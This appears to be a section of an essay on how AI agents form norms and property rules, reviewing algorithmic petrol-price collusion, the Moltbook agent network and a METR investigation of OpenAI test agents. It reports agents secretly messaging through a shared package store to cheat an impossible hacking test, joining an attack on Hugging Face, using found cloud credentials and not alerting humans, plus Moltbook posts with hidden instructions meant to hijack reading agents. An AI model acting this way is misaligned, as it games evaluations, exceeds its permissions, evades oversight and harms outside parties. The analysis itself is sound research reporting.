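Pricing software provides field evidence that programs can coordinate at other people's expense. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals.

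In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at stations without competitors. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

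This is coordination, and drivers paid higher prices because of it. It is less clear whether the programs also punished price cuts, as Calvano's did in the laboratory, because the researchers saw the prices but not the software. The programs also did not make rules for their own benefit, since humans bought them and kept the profits. Competition authorities can break up a cartel, but competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and two programs can keep prices high without an agreement.

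### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Some agents appeared to found religions and declare hostility toward humanity, and news outlets around the world reported this as a sign that machines were forming a society.

Humans were behind most of the famous episodes. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) concluded from the timing of agents' posts that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals. An agent acting without human help therefore posts in a steady rhythm, which is disrupted when a human prompts it.

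Even an agent that posted on schedule wasn't fully independent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that its operator wrote files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some operators left their agents more freedom than others. Humans also got past the checks meant to keep them out and ran large spam campaigns. Some posts contained hidden instructions meant to take control of any agent that read them. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some "agents" may be people.

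Studies of the ordinary traffic disagree about how much order there was. *MoltNet* (2026), which covered about 148,000 agents, found that communities settled on norms, and that agents objected when others broke them but tended to withdraw from disputes rather than escalate them. Researchers from the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence found that agents didn't learn from each other or form anything like social structures, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. Both findings could be true, because agents trained on human forums can imitate their manners without forming lasting relationships.

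Moltbook provides very little evidence about property rules. Agents lost nothing by ignoring objections, and posts aren't scarce the way machines or energy are. Lee and colleagues argue that if agents have little autonomy, their interactions form a society of the people who operate them. That describes much of Moltbook quite well.

### A message board that agents built for themselves

A better record comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each with its own task and no permission to contact the others. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Some agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages and began working together to cheat on the test.

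Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scoring them.

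The agents divided up the work quickly. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those issued on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came directly or indirectly from this agent. METR relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts and warns that the models may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

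New habits spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. A few hours later another agent independently had the same idea, because the main list of messages had become too long. This mailbox received replies, other agents copied the practice, and METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

### Claims on shared files

The agents also developed something close to a property rule. Some shared files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. Other agents could post HOLD to stop an action or VETO to forbid it.

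In one case, a team had put an agent that METR calls B in charge of a file in shared storage. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Another agent, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to upload it, reasoning: "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later came back, thanked D and took charge of the file again. Like the Californian miners, the agents had to decide when an absent owner had given up a claim, and they warned the owner first.

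Other claims were less secure. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten a file despite its HOLD, and planned to restore the file and post a VETO. A third noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway.

METR describes complaints, vetoes and repairs in these disputes, but nothing that made the offender worse off. The agents applied stronger pressure when they wanted volunteers for experiments that could ruin a volunteer's chance of passing the test. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently gave in. This was persuasion rather than punishment, since no agent threatened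 to exclude it or withhold help.

The agents also couldn't be sure who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. Such signatures would help the kind of record-keeper that Milgrom and colleagues describe. But at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it, and an agent could still have created a new name and key.

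### Why they needed so little enforcement

About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, and nearly all had the same goal. A general way to cheat the test would help every agent that had been given an impossible task, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring, 25 as following an assignment, and 21 as aiming to help their peers or the group.

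METR noticed no free-riding and found only a few explicit trades. In one, two agents agreed to help keep a shared file in place for each other. Like the most cooperative models in the public-goods experiment, these agents had little to punish. We can't tell from the board what the same agents would have done if they had been competing for the same machines.

Lee and colleagues would probably not call this a society either, because they require each member to have objectives it could pursue against the others. But the agents had separate tasks and sometimes hesitated to give up their own chances, so they weren't simply parts of one system. Training may also explain some of their behaviour. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

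### Outsiders to the board

The agents' rules gave much less protection to anyone outside the group. One agent obtained login details for a cloud computing service, noted that no other agent had placed a HOLD on them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The company that owned the account had no say. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it, although many recognised that it went beyond their task.

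There was at least one exception. An agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher from someone else's account and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first one obeyed. The veto protected a human who knew nothing about the discussion and couldn't have retaliated. But it came from one agent's scruples, and METR found that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did.

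Yudkowsky and Soares predict this pattern, but it only weakly supports their view, because these agents weren't rivals. Assadi's argument also concerns agents with property of their own that a bad precedent could endanger, and these agents had no such property.

### Who could switch them off

The agents' order depended on computers that humans controlled. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the shared store because agents had overloaded it. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. No agent in METR's transcripts tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it. Some agents treated the board itself as the authority to report problems to.

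Humans could shut down a board, but this didn't stop agents from making new ones. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day new agents were exchanging messages again. After the attack, another group of agents found the main board and began signing their messages the same way the first group had.
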